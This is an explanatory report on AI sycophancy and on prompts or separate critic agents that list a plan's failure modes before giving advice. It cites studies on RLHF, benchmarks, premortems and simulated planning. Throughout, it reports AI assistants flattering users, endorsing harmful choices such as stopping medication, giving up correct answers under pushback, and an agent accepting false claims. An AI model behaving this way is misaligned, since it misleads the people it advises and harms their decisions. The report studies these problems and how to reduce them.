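# Asking an AI to list failure modes before it gives advice: prompts, red-team agents and their limits

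## Why assistants endorse weak plans, and what the failure-first prompt asks for

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are language models trained to respond to requests. People bring them business ideas, career moves and software designs, and the assistants often endorse these plans too readily. One remedy is a failure-first prompt, an instruction to list the ways a plan could fail before recommending anything. Another is to give a separate copy of the model the sole task of criticizing the plan.

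In April 2025, a Reddit user told ChatGPT about a joke business selling literal "shit on a stick". According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong*, ChatGPT called the idea genius and suggested putting $30,000 into it. The blogger Simon Willison reproduced part of the answer, including the words "absolutely brilliant". Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* lists a more serious reply from the same episode, which endorsed a user's decision to stop taking medication. OpenAI had just updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update within days.

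Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or please the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. Agreeing with someone who is right is no fault, so *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) counts only inappropriate agreement, where a reply endorses something that called for correction, qualification or resistance. This makes sycophancy about plans awkward to measure, because somebody has to decide whether a plan was good before calling the praise sycophantic.

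### How training on approval can produce it

A language model first learns to predict text from an enormous body of writing. Developers then train it further to make it an assistant. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the usual order, in which the company tunes the model on examples of ideal replies, has it write its own, rates them, and adjusts the model to make highly rated replies more likely.

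Some of those ratings come from people, who compare two replies to the same request and pick the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices and can then score any reply without a person. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out how a leaning among the raters can grow on its way through this machinery. Suppose raters pick the agreeing reply somewhat more often than its merits warrant. In the standard set-up, the probability that raters prefer one reply to another depends only on the difference between the two scores. The reward model can fit the raters' leaning only by scoring agreement higher. Training then multiplies the probability of each reply by a factor that grows exponentially with its score. In the simplest case, where all agreeing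 replies share one score and all correcting replies share another, this gives:

odds of agreeing after training = odds before × e^(β × score gap)

Here β is how strongly the training favours high scores. Suppose a model endorses some mistaken belief 40% of the time, and endorsing it scores one point higher than correcting it (numbers chosen only to show the arithmetic). After training, the model endorses the belief 64% of the time if β is 1, and 83% if β is 2. If raters favour correction instead, the gap turns negative and the same training makes the model less sycophantic. The training has little effect on a model that hardly ever endorsed the belief to begin with.

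Much therefore depends on whether real reward models score agreement above correction. Shapira and colleagues took factual questions, added a user's wrong belief to each, and had a model write 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies per question. Publicly available reward models gave agreement the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of the questions, and correction scored higher on the rest. On the questions where agreement scored higher, selecting the top-scoring reply from increasingly large pools made sycophantic answers more common, as the theory predicts.

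Human raters seem to lean towards replies that agree with the user, but how strongly varies between datasets. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, analysed preference data from Anthropic, which makes Claude, and found that matching the user's beliefs and biases was consistently among the best predictors of which reply people chose. Raters also favoured truthful replies. Bhattacharjee and colleagues, at Meta, later looked at three such datasets and found a weaker signal. Ties were the most common result in all three. Raters preferred the more validating reply more often than the less validating one, by 10.6 percentage points in the Anthropic data, 8.6 in votes from the public site Chatbot Arena, and 1.5 in Community Alignment, a dataset with annotators from five countries. Much of that gap came from cases where the user was right. When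 users made invalid claims about moral or personal matters, Chatbot Arena voters still favoured validation, by 23.4 points, while the Community Alignment annotators leaned slightly against it. The preference for validation seems to depend a good deal on who the raters are and what they think their job is.

The pressure also comes from models that developers use as judges to grade replies against written criteria. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that criteria for a harmless-sounding value such as supportiveness could reward replies for validating the user's views. When they trained a small model using criteria for twenty values, it agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% when the criteria favoured the opposite values. That difference is modest, given that they had picked values they thought likely to encourage such agreement.

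The GPT-4o episode probably also had several causes. OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had held sycophancy in check. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the users who tried it in advance liked it, and OpenAI released it.

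### Agreeing, giving way and accepting the premise

A café owner who wants help opening a second branch might tell an assistant that rents in the district have fallen when they have risen, and the assistant might agree. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) counts this kind of agreement with a false claim as sycophantic only if the model answers the same question correctly when the user's opinion is left out. Otherwise, the model may not know the right answer.

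Or the assistant might state the rents correctly and then back down when the owner writes "Are you sure?" Researchers usually study this behavior using facts they can check.

The owner might also say nothing false. Suppose they ask for a marketing plan for the second café, but the figures in the conversation show that the first one loses money every month. The assistant could write an excellent plan without contradicting any facts or giving in to pressure, and still help the owner towards a bad decision. Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ELEPHANT*, call this framing sycophancy, which means adopting the user's framing without questioning its assumptions. It matters most for advice, because anyone who asks for help with a plan usually assumes that the plan is worth carrying out.

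ELEPHANT is a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions for comparing models. On its 3,027 open-ended requests for advice, eleven models left the user's framing unchallenged in 88% of replies on average, compared with 60% of replies written by people. A second set contained statements from an advice forum that rested on doubtful assumptions ("I think my partner doesn't care about me"), and the models did not challenge the assumption 86% of the time. People mostly accept each other's premises too, and much of that is ordinary cooperation.

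Cheng and colleagues also checked whether preference data rewarded the behaviour. Preferred replies were more validating and less direct than rejected ones, but they were no more likely to accept the user's framing. Training on approval therefore explains reasonably well why assistants compliment users, but much less well why they leave the premise unexamined. They may do so simply because they mostly learn to answer the question as asked.

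Complimenting the user is separate from endorsing a weak plan. An assistant could drop every "brilliant" and still plan the second café. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) finds that most excessive praise exaggerates the quality of the user's work. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) concludes that different forms of sycophancy may not respond to the same fix.

The cruder forms of sycophancy have become less common in the newest models, though unevenly. *Social Influence Pressure on LLM Agents in Delegated Audit Judgment* (2026) notes that recent benchmarks show sycophancy weakening. In an informal trial for TWiT's *Will AI Tell You When You're Wrong?* (2026), the presenter Mikah Sargent pushed GPT-6 three times on each of two facts, and it kept the right answer every time. Asked about a quarrel between friends, it kept its verdict but softened it from firm to "only slightly" after two objections that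 added no new facts. But Illingworth (2026), in *I Told ChatGPT I Was a Scientist*, relays a report from UNESCO and University College London in which all 15 models tested gave up a significant share of their correct answers about climate, mostly at the first objection.

These results don't establish how current models treat a bad premise. Cheng and colleagues ran their tests between March and September 2025, so their figures describe older systems. They do show that a model can be less sycophantic in one kind of task without being so in another. GPT-5, which OpenAI had presented as less sycophantic, scored fairly low for sycophancy on general advice but accepted the doubtful assumptions more often than any other model tested. Results were also uneven for business requests. Ozturk Birim, Marozzo and Kazancoglu (2026), in *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy*,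 gave four models flawed directives from managers, and some challenged the assumptions while others tended to comply.

Flattering advice does not necessarily make decisions worse. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, had 1,500 people state which way they were leaning on tasks such as investing or sharing money, and let some of them talk to a chatbot before choosing. The chatbot gave 63% more arguments for a person's initial leaning than against it. Yet people who had leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than those who had no chat. Most of the 249 researchers surveyed for the study had predicted the opposite. Conlon and Schwardmann attribute the result to users discounting the slant they expect while still picking up useful information. Making the chatbot more flattering weakened the effect but did not reverse it. The tasks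 were short and well defined, unlike a plan that a person has worked on for months.

### The failure-first prompt

Many users now ask for the missing criticism directly. PCWorld's *This prompt trick forces AI to stop flattering you and think harder* (April 2026) calls this "failure-first" or "inversion" prompting and describes it as common among programmers who want to pressure-test suggestions from AI coding tools. One version, from a Reddit forum, asks what would break the answer fastest and what a sceptic would attack, then requests a corrected answer. A member of the University of Iowa's AI support team proposed a shorter version, in which the assistant pretends to disagree with a recommendation and gives the strongest counterargument.

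The fullest version came from the PCWorld writer's own AI assistant. The prompt asks the model to play a harsh sceptic or "Red Team" auditor and name three to five specific ways its proposed solution could fail, or places where its reasoning is most likely to break. The model should explain these failure modes before it gives its final recommendation, which should include safeguards against each.

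Many users credit the idea to Charlie Munger, the investor and long-time vice chairman of Berkshire Hathaway, who advised people to "invert" by asking how they might fail at a goal before asking how to reach it. Tom's Guide's *I asked ChatGPT to use Charlie Munger's 'Inversion rule'* applied this rule to career goals. The idea also resembles the premortem, an exercise in which people assume that a plan has already failed and explain why.

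The longer prompt tells the assistant to attack its own proposed solution, which may not include the user's plan. An assistant that took this literally would give the café owner risks in the marketing campaign, such as overspending on advertisements, without examining the decision to open a second branch. Someone who wants that decision examined would do better to say so.

PCWorld's evidence is the writer's own experience, in which the prompt almost always got the assistant to slow down and point out flaws in its own arguments. Gemini once gushed "I love this approach" before agreeing to put the plan "through the wringer".

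### Prompts, context windows and agents

A user can type a failure-first prompt into a single conversation or make it a standing instruction. A standing instruction usually goes in the system prompt, which is text that the model receives before the user's messages and that sets its role and rules. Changing the system prompt is much quicker than retraining the model. OpenAI edited GPT-4o's system prompt on a Sunday night to reduce its flattery, and fully returning to the older model then took about 24 hours.

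The context window is the text a model can take into account at one time, including the system prompt, the conversation so far and any documents or stored facts about the user. Both the content of this text and its position can change the answer. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before a question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points on average across 14 models. The effect shrank when a long conversation separated the profile from the question.

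An agent is a model that works towards a goal over several steps, often using tools such as a web browser or a company database, and acts on what it finds. Its sycophancy can therefore lead to an action. *Social Influence Pressure on LLM Agents in Delegated Audit Judgment* cites an agent for screening sales leads that accepted a self-interested salesperson's claim in nearly every case where the company's records contradicted it.

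A red-team agent is a model instance assigned to find faults in another agent's proposal. The "Red Team" auditor in the popular prompt is instead a role that one model plays within a single reply. In this report, red teaming always targets a proposal, but AI companies also use the term for attacks on the model itself. When OpenAI lists "red teaming" among its pre-release checks, it means that people attack the model to see whether it can cause harm.

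The press accounts don't establish whether the prompt reduces flattery, whether it improves the advice so that someone who follows it ends up with a better plan, or whether the faults the model lists are real. Gemini's reply suggests that the answers can differ, since it contained both criticism and flattery. The last question may be the hardest to judge from inside a conversation, because a model told to find three to five faults can list that many for a sound plan too.

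## How the prompt is built, and the human techniques it borrows

Failure-first prompts vary in wording, but the fuller ones combine the same few instructions. An illustrative version might read:

> Assume it is two years from now and this plan has failed. Acting as a sceptical reviewer, list up to five specific causes. For each one, cite the evidence from what I've told you, say how likely it is, and name something I could check this month. Only then tell me whether to go ahead, and say which causes changed your advice.

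The prompt instructs the model to assume failure, act as a critic and list a limited number of faults, with evidence and likelihoods, before giving its verdict. It also specifies how the recommendation should use those faults. People used most of these instructions on each other long before chatbots existed, and psychologists have tested several.

### Assuming the plan has failed

Someone who asks whether a plan could fail may hear "probably not". Asking why it failed rules out that answer. Psychologists call this prospective hindsight, which means imagining that a future event has already happened and explaining why.

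The usual evidence for the premortem is a 1989 paper by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington. According to Collins in *The premortem*, people who imagined that an event had certainly occurred gave about 30% more reasons for it than people who considered that it might occur. The 1989 paper did not assess whether the reasons were good. But when the psychologist Gary Klein presented the premortem to business readers in 2007, he cited the paper as showing a 30% gain in people's ability to identify reasons correctly. That is a much stronger claim, because someone who lists thirteen reasons instead of ten may have added three bad ones.

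In Klein's premortem, the leader announces that the plan has failed spectacularly after the team has heard it. Each member privately writes down every reason they can think of for the failure, including those they would normally leave out because of politeness or office politics. They take turns reading out one reason at a time, starting with the project manager, who later uses the full list to strengthen the plan.

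Klein designed the exercise largely to get people to speak up. Patty McDermott of MITRE, an American research organisation, describes a class in which he asked for comments on the agenda and nobody offered any. When he then asked who had silently questioned it, hands shot up.

In 2010, Klein, Veinott and Wiggins tested the technique by having 178 university students assess a lockdown plan for H1N1 flu under five conditions. According to Collins, imagining that the plan had failed lowered confidence about twice as much as listing pros and cons, or cons alone. When the students went on to propose solutions, confidence recovered most in the premortem group. The experiment shows that the exercise makes people less sure of a plan, but not whether the plan deserved less confidence.

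A smaller experiment by Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020), in *Premortem*, compared imagining failure with imagining success. The 53 students read a university's plan for responding to a possible security breach, and those who imagined failure lost more confidence in it than those who imagined success or did an unrelated task. The drop could reflect useful criticism, or it could reflect explanation bias, in which people who explain a hypothetical outcome then judge it more likely. Explanation bias would lower confidence in a sound plan too.

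A 2016 study by Gallop and colleagues, which Collins also describes, gives better evidence about the quality of the faults than a drop in confidence does. They put 101 experienced programme managers and engineers into teams of four to six and gave each team 45 minutes to find risks in a plan to add a new kind of fuse to a torpedo. Some teams used a premortem and others ordinary brainstorming. Expert judges, who did not know which method a team had used, rated more of the premortem teams' risks as both creative and plausible. The scenario came from a real project, and the premortem teams were also better at naming serious problems that the original planners had missed. However, the study had only about twenty teams.

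Premortems are widely used, but there is little evidence that they lead to better outcomes. Collins calls the academic literature on them thin, and Keysor and colleagues note that researchers have run few controlled, randomised experiments.

It is also unclear how much of the human exercise's value remains when a chatbot does it. You On AI's *The Pre-Mortem Technique* reports that Klein, in an April 2025 essay, thought language models produced impressively good lists of risks in minutes, while a team might need an hour or more. But reading a model's list does not give a junior employee a safe opportunity to criticise the boss's favourite project. The leader does not learn who notices which problems, and the team does not develop a shared understanding of what to do if one occurs.

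Someone planning alone loses less, because there was no team to begin with. Fear of a boss doesn't hold back the model's criticism either, though its training may have favoured approval, as described earlier. Telling the model that the plan has failed makes criticism the helpful response, which might work against that training. *Adaptive Planning* (Veinott and Lehman, 2024) made an initial comparison of students' and GPT-4's reasons for a plan's failure, in a qualitative case study of a single plan.

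### Casting the model as a critic

The "harsh sceptic" in many failure-first prompts resembles a devil's advocate, a person assigned to argue against a position even if they agree with it. The Catholic Church gave the role its name in 1587, when it began appointing someone to argue against candidates for sainthood.

The social psychologist Charlan Nemeth has spent years testing whether an assigned critic works as well as a sincere one. In an experiment described in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018), people sat in groups of four, separated by partitions, and discussed by computer how much compensation an injured person should receive. The participants all favoured a low sum, and the messages they saw from the others were scripted. In some groups, one scripted member argued for a high sum, seemingly out of conviction. In others, that member made the same arguments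 after the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate.

People who faced the sincere dissenter wrote down more thoughts of their own and considered both sides, while those who faced the devil's advocate produced more thoughts defending the view they already held.

*Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) used a management problem to test whether a devil's advocate has more effect when the group believes the advocate is sincere. In one condition the group knew that the advocate held the assigned view, in another that the advocate held the opposite view, and in a third they did not know. None of these versions significantly changed the number or quality of the solutions people proposed afterwards. Only sincere dissent did, even though the arguments were again the same. Nemeth suggests that people engage differently with someone who is playing a part, since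 there is no point in trying to change that person's mind.

Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey found a similar pattern among 201 employees and managers working in groups of three. Groups whose members really disagreed were less prone than groups using devil's advocacy to look only for information that supported their favourite option.

A user who types "play a harsh sceptic" knows that the model would have criticised any plan. If Nemeth's results carry over, such a user may read the faults and become more attached to the plan. But these experiments measured how people react to criticism, and are much weaker evidence about whether a role changes the faults that a model finds. The role could help by making criticism the expected response. It could also make the reply sound severe without making it more accurate, or lead the model to attack a sensible plan because a harsh critic would.

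In an interview for Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth speaks more favourably of a slower exercise. After choosing a stock, staff at an investment company spend several days writing a case that the decision is wrong, then answer questions about it. Nemeth considers this close to real dissent. For a prompt, this suggests asking for a detailed argument that the user can question, and worrying less about the persona.

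### Asking for a number, evidence and likelihoods

Asking for a set number of faults keeps the model from stopping after one easy objection. But the user chooses that number, and it doesn't reflect how many faults the plan has. A model can list that many faults even for a sound plan, and it will probably write every item in the same confident tone. If a plan has nine serious faults and the prompt asks for five, the other four may never appear. Asking for "up to five" at least permits a shorter list. A prompt can also tell the model to say so when it finds nothing that would change its advice.

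To keep out filler, McDermott recommends that facilitators tell participants to go beyond answers such as "budget, time, or management" and accept only reasons that nobody has already given. Participants then suggest ways to make failure less likely. A model's list needs similar rules, because "poor marketing" and "not enough customers" can easily appear as separate items when they describe the same problem.

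Asking for evidence makes filler easier to spot. The user can check an item that quotes a figure from their own plan, but not a generic one such as "competition may be fierce." An item can also point to a missing fact, provided the model labels it as missing. Asking for evidence doesn't help when the model supplies its own without looking it up, such as an average failure rate for small businesses. A prompt can ask the model to separate the user's statements, information from sources and its own assumptions.

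Likelihoods should help the user decide which faults to address first. *The pre-mortem*, a short online guide, prompts the model to note how likely each failure felt and how much damage it did. The guide warns that a model will produce plausible failures whether or not they are real, and that the model's rankings are invented. The user has no reason to prefer "a 40% chance of running out of cash" to "quite likely" unless a calculation or comparable cases support the percentage, even though it looks like a measurement.

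The guide also includes requests for the assumptions that the user is treating as facts and the earliest signs that things are going wrong. The request about assumptions addresses a weakness that Cheng and colleagues found in ELEPHANT: models usually left the user's framing unchallenged. The user can still use the warning signs after deciding to go ahead.

### Asking for doubts after the first answer

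Some prompts have the model answer first and then explain why its answer might be wrong. Psychologists have studied the same step in people, using questions with numerical answers so they could measure whether second thoughts improved accuracy.

Herzog and Hertwig (2009), in *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind*, had 101 students estimate the dates of 40 historical events twice. Before the second estimate, about half of the students were told to assume that their first was wrong, think of reasons why, and decide whether it was too high or too low. Averaging the two estimates improved accuracy by 4.1 percentage points for these students, compared with 0.3 points for those who received no such instructions. Averaging a student's first estimate with another student's improved accuracy by 7.1 points. About a quarter of the students who received the instructions became less accurate.

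The second estimates alone were not reliably better than the first. The gain came from averaging the two, because when one date is too early and the other too late, the errors partly cancel out. A failure-first prompt usually has no averaging step. The model lists faults and issues one recommendation, which leaves out any more favourable judgement it would otherwise have made.

Researchers also dispute whether the instructions helped at all. In *Quantifying Accuracy Improvement in Sets of Pooled Judgments*, White and Antonakis noticed that students without instructions gave the same answer twice about 20% of the time, while those with instructions almost never did. Averaging two identical answers doesn't reduce the error. Herzog and Hertwig had calculated the gain from averaging on each question and then taken each student's median gain, which was exactly zero for 29 of the 51 students without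 instructions. White and Antonakis instead compared each student's median error before and after averaging. By this measure, averaging reduced the error by 5.1 years in both groups.

Herzog and Hertwig (2013) conceded in their reply, *The crowd within and the benefits of dialectical bootstrapping*, that the advantage depends on the measure. They defended their own measure, arguing that people really are reluctant to change their minds and that the instructions were meant to overcome this. That defence is fair, but the experiment is still weak support for the idea that looking for reasons to doubt an answer works better than just answering again.

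Deciding the direction of the error can even do harm. In *The Psychology of Second Guesses*, Gaertig and Simmons (2021) ran nine studies with 8,465 participants, some of whom had to say whether their first guess was too high or too low before guessing again. Having to say this made them more likely to give a second guess that was more extreme than the first in the same direction. On most questions, it reduced the benefit of averaging the two guesses, and sometimes eliminated or reversed it. It helped only when the correct answer was extreme.

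Averaging a second guess with the first helps only if the second moves in the right direction, and not too far. If the truth is 50 and the first guess is 45, the average improves on the first guess only when the second lies between 45 and 65. A second guess of 40 makes the average worse, however carefully the person reasoned. A failure-first prompt sets the direction in advance by telling the model that the plan looks better than it is. That should help if the model would otherwise have judged the plan too favourably, but it moves the judgement further from the truth if the model would have been correct or too harsh.

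Hills (2025), in *Could you be wrong*, applied this line of research to chatbots with the prompt "Could you be wrong?" Hills first had ChatGPT pair the names Sara and John with a list of words. It gave Sara "home" and "family" and gave John "salary" and "career". When Hills then used the prompt, ChatGPT replied that it had followed traditional gender stereotypes.

In a second case, ChatGPT answered a multiple-choice question about a disease of the Glianorex, an organ researchers had made up, although "I don't know" was among the options. After the follow-up question, it noted that the disease appeared to be fictional. In a third, it explained why too much choice puts people off choosing, and mentioned only when prompted that the evidence was disputed. An analysis of 50 experiments had found an average effect close to zero.

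Hills ran each case more than ten times and got comparable results with models from Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. The cases show that a model's first answer can leave out relevant information the model has. But each case began with an answer that was biased, unfounded or incomplete, so they do not show how the question affects a sound answer. Hills also cites the roughly tenfold advantage in Herzog and Hertwig's experiment, a figure that depends on their choice of measure.

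### Faults before the verdict

Hills argues that a model has to write something down before it can evaluate it. Asking for faults first is consistent with this when a user brings a plan, because the plan is already in the conversation and the model can examine it before giving a verdict. If the model has to devise the solution itself, it needs to write a draft first so that it has something to criticise.

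The order of the list and the verdict can matter because a language model writes a small piece of text at a time, and the probability of each new piece depends on everything already in its context window. The list can therefore influence the verdict only if it comes first. Otherwise, the verdict may influence the list. For example, a model that has just recommended opening a café is more likely to list faults that a café owner can easily fix.

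Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *InvThink*, give a formal account of putting failures first. Their system aims to make models safer, so its lists contain harms that an answer could cause, but the structure also fits advice about plans. Let x be the user's request and y the answer. Between them, the model writes a failure representation z, made up of possible harms (H), an analysis of their consequences (A) and constraints that the answer should respect (M):

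z = (H, A, M)

z ~ p(z | x)

y ~ p(y | x, z)

The second line means that the model samples a list from all those it might write in response to the request. In the third line, it samples an answer given both the request and that particular list. The overall probability of an answer is therefore its probability after each possible list, weighted by how often the model writes that list:

p(y | x) = Σ p(z | x) × p(y | x, z), summed over all possible lists z

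Suppose a model writes a vague list half the time and a specific list half the time, and that it recommends opening the café in 90% of cases after a vague list and 30% after a specific one. Overall, it recommends opening 60% of the time, and getting it to write specific lists more often would lower that figure. But the equations don't require the two percentages to differ. If the model recommends opening 90% of the time after either list, then p(y | x, z) is the same for both, and the list has no effect on the verdict.

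Training a model to list harms before it answers does not ensure that the answer uses the list. Kim and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro write example lists, with an average of 2.4 harms per request, and trained other models to reproduce each list followed by its answer. They then used reinforcement learning, in which the model wrote four lists with answers for each request and the training favoured those that scored higher for safety. The score depended only on the final answer, so equally safe answers earned the same reward whether or not they used their lists. Kim and colleagues report less harmful answers, but that does not by itself show how far each answer relied on its list.

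Many current models also write out reasoning before their visible reply. A model may reach its verdict in that reasoning, before it writes the list, even though the list comes first in the reply.

The last part of the prompt is meant to connect the list to the advice. The version in PCWorld asks for safeguards against each failure mode. This is sensible for a good plan with fixable faults, but it can just make a bad plan longer. People do something similar. *Premortems in Game Development Teams* (Roose, Lehman and Veinott, 2023) followed ten teams, who listed an average of 17.8 reasons why their game might fail and 16.7 ways to prevent it. Excessive complexity was among the main reasons, yet few teams scaled their games back. A prompt should therefore allow the advice to be "don't do this" or "do something smaller".

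Asking the model which items changed its advice makes the connection between the list and the advice easier to follow, but the model can write a convincing explanation that is false. A user can test the connection by removing one serious fault from the list and asking for a recommendation in a new conversation. Answers vary by chance, so a single comparison means little, but if the advice stays the same over several tries, that fault probably had little influence.

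### An invented example: leaving a job to open a café

This example is invented, including the figures and the model's replies. An office manager who has never worked in a café wants to leave her job and open one. She has $90,000 in savings and would spend $60,000 of it fitting out a shop. The landlord wants a five-year lease at $4,500 a month. Staff, utilities and insurance would cost another $9,000 a month, and she needs $3,500 a month to live on. She expects each customer to spend $7, of which $2.45 would pay for ingredients and packaging. The café would open 26 days a month. She gives an assistant these details and asks whether she should quit.

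An ordinary answer starts with congratulations on following her passion and reassurance that her savings put her in a strong position. It recommends a distinctive menu, a lively social media account and a detailed business plan, then encourages her to go ahead. Some of this is reasonable advice for someone who already owns a café, but none of it helps her decide whether to open one.

She then asks for five ways the plan could fail. The assistant lists strong competition, cash-flow problems, weak marketing, difficulty finding staff and burnout. It still recommends going ahead, with careful planning. The reply now contains criticism, but the same five faults would fit almost any café, good or bad, so she learns nothing from them about this one.

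A specific list uses her figures. Her monthly costs, including her own living expenses, are $17,000, and each customer contributes $4.55 after ingredients and packaging. To break even, she needs about 3,740 customers a month, or 144 a day. If only 80 come each day, she loses about $7,500 a month, and the $30,000 left after fitting out the shop lasts four months.

| Vague fault | Specific fault | What she can check |
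|---|---|---|
| Strong competition | She needs about 144 customers a day and has no evidence that the street can supply them | Count customers at the two nearest cafés on two weekdays and a Saturday |
| Cash-flow problems | At 80 customers a day, her money runs out in four months | Find out whether she can cut the cost of fitting out the shop or raise more money |
| Not on the vague list | The lease commits her to $270,000 in rent, and she could still owe it after the café closes | Ask the landlord for the right to leave after 18 months |
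| Burnout | She has never done the work and may dislike it or do it badly | Work weekend shifts in a café for two months |

The recommendation that follows is to keep the job for now and not sign the lease. She should do the count, speak to the landlord and take the weekend shifts. If the nearby cafés serve only 90 people a day, she should give up this site. The plan becomes much more reasonable if they comfortably exceed 144, the landlord agrees to an earlier exit and she still likes the work, though busy cafés nearby would not prove that hers would be busy. She would also have to find a cheaper shop or another $38,000, because a slow start of nine months at 80 customers a day would cost about $68,000.

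The specific list has four items. If she had insisted on a fifth, the assistant might have added that the price of coffee beans could rise by half. If the beans for a cup cost 40 cents and every customer buys one cup, that would raise the number of customers she needs from 144 to about 150 a day. The risk is real, but it would not change the decision. The assistant might also have told her that the café had a 35% chance of closing within a year. She would have no way to check that number, though it would look as solid as the 144, which she could recalculate from her own figures.

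## Whether listing failures first produces better plans

The invented café example can show what a useful list of faults looks like, but not whether such lists lead to better plans. To test that, researchers have to score plans by something other than how convincing they sound. A program can simulate a cooking plan or check a factual answer within minutes, whereas the full results of signing a five-year lease take five years to appear, so most researchers have used artificial worlds or factual questions.

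The criticism comes at different points in these studies. A model can check each step of a plan before writing it, criticise a complete plan before anyone carries it out, or list dangers before writing anything. With a failure-first prompt, the model criticises a complete plan if the user brings one, but it can look for failures as it goes if it has to write the plan itself.

### Cooking in a simulated kitchen

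In *SIMMER*, Lu, Zhang and Zhang (2026) had six models write plans for 100 cooking tasks and ran every plan in a simulated kitchen. A plan is a list of small actions, such as opening the fridge or grabbing a knife, and an average task involves about 27 of them. The simulator has rules for 77 actions and 262 objects. It carries out the actions in order and tracks where everything is, what is dirty and which appliances are on.

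Some failures are immediate, as when the robot cook tries to grab an egg while holding a bowl and can't. A premortem is supposed to find latent failures, in which every action works but the result is still bad. If the robot slices raw chicken and then chops salad on the same unwashed board, nothing stops it, and no later step can make the salad safe.

Lu and colleagues compared three methods. The plain prompt described the kitchen and asked for a plan. In the critique condition, the model got its finished plan back with a checklist and wrote a corrected version. In the foresight condition, before committing to each step, the model had to check what the robot was holding, whether the action was possible, what it would change and whether it created a hazard. The table gives the average number of failures per plan.

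| Model | Plain prompt | Critique of the finished plan | Foresight at each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 2.86 | 1.62 | 0.81 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.70 | 2.16 | 0.84 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 2.47 | 3.01 | 1.45 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 6.54 | 7.10 | 2.89 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 6.15 | 5.72 | 5.44 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 6.53 | 6.76 | 5.30 |

The critique removed more than 40% of failures for GPT-5.4 and Claude. Qwen improved slightly, and the other three models got worse. Lu and colleagues suspect that weaker models cannot reason well enough to criticise their own plans reliably. Foresight lowered the average number of failures for all six models, though every Llama plan still had at least one. GPT-5.4 did best, with 54 out of 100 plans free of failures, compared with 13 under the plain prompt.

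Foresight's advantage over the critique came mostly from having fewer impossible actions. For the strongest models, the two methods left similar numbers of latent failures. GPT-5.4 went from 1.11 latent failures per plan to 0.40 with the critique and 0.34 with foresight. Claude went from 1.06 to 0.26 with the critique and 0.30 with foresight. A strong model seems to find hidden hazards about as well in a finished plan as in one it is still writing, which is fairly good news for someone who already has a plan.

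Lu and colleagues also tested each half of the foresight prompt separately on GPT-5.4. When they told it only to keep track of objects and actions, impossible actions fell from 1.75 per plan to 0.69, but latent failures stayed at 1.13. When they told it only to check for hazards, latent failures fell by about half, to 0.55, and impossible actions barely fell. With both halves, latent failures fell further, to 0.34, perhaps because finding some hazards requires keeping track of earlier steps, such as whether a cutting board has touched chicken.

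Telling a model to look for hazards therefore has an effect that telling it to be careful does not. But the instructions also specified which hazards to look for. The hazard check mentions using one board for raw protein and vegetables, touching food with unwashed hands and serving uncooked eggs, which are the kinds of mistake the simulator scores. The critique checklist is similar and even includes turning off the stove. The experiment therefore tests whether a model can apply a good checklist. It is much weaker evidence of whether the model would identify the dangers itself, as it would have to if a user typed only "list five ways this could fail".

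Examples help too. When Lu and colleagues showed GPT-5.4 some latent failures in the prompt, without asking for foresight, its average fell from 2.86 to 1.70. The foresight prompt did not contain these examples, so its 0.81 does not include their effect. It had only the short sample of correct formatting that was also in the plain prompt.

The comparison was not entirely fair, however. In the critique condition, Lu and colleagues told models to output the corrected plan without any reasoning. They also set GPT-5.4's reasoning level to low for the plain prompt and high for foresight, and let Claude reason at length only with foresight. Some of foresight's gain for these two models may therefore come from extra thinking. The other four models kept the same settings throughout, and their failures still fell by between 12% and 56%. The separate trials of the two halves also suggest that the wording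 mattered, because each half mainly reduced the failures it mentioned.

The size of the gain is also a little uncertain. The averages for GPT-5.4 differ by 2.05 failures per plan, but the significance test in the appendix gives a mean difference of 1.48. Either would be a large improvement.

### A list of errors from past runs

Researchers can list a kitchen's familiar hazards in advance. For less familiar work, the list may come from an agent's own past failures. In *PreFlect*, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026) built a critic, or "reflector", that reads an agent's plan before the agent acts on it. The reflector is a separate instance of the same model, so it is a red-team agent as this report uses the term.

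They made its list of errors in several steps:

1. They ran an ordinary agent three times on each of 100 questions that required it to combine facts from several sources.
2. They kept the 32 questions that the agent had answered correctly in some runs and incorrectly in others.
3. Gemini 3 Pro compared the good and bad runs of each question and explained which planning mistakes made the difference. This produced 68 diagnoses.
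4. The model merged the diagnoses into four types of error, and the researchers removed one that concerned the wording of searches more than planning.

The remaining errors are failing to check an answer against every condition in the question, relying on search snippets without reading the pages, and continuing to use a tool that does not work. In an example of the first error, the agent had to name the character that an actor from *Sleepy Hollow* played in the final six Harry Potter films. In a failed run, it chose Richard Griffiths without checking whether he was in all six, while in successful runs it found Michael Gambon.

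Comparing good and bad runs of the same task keeps out the filler that spoiled the vague list for the café. An error gets onto this list only if it seems to separate the failed runs from the successful ones. "The information may be hard to find" is true of both, so it would not explain why a run failed.

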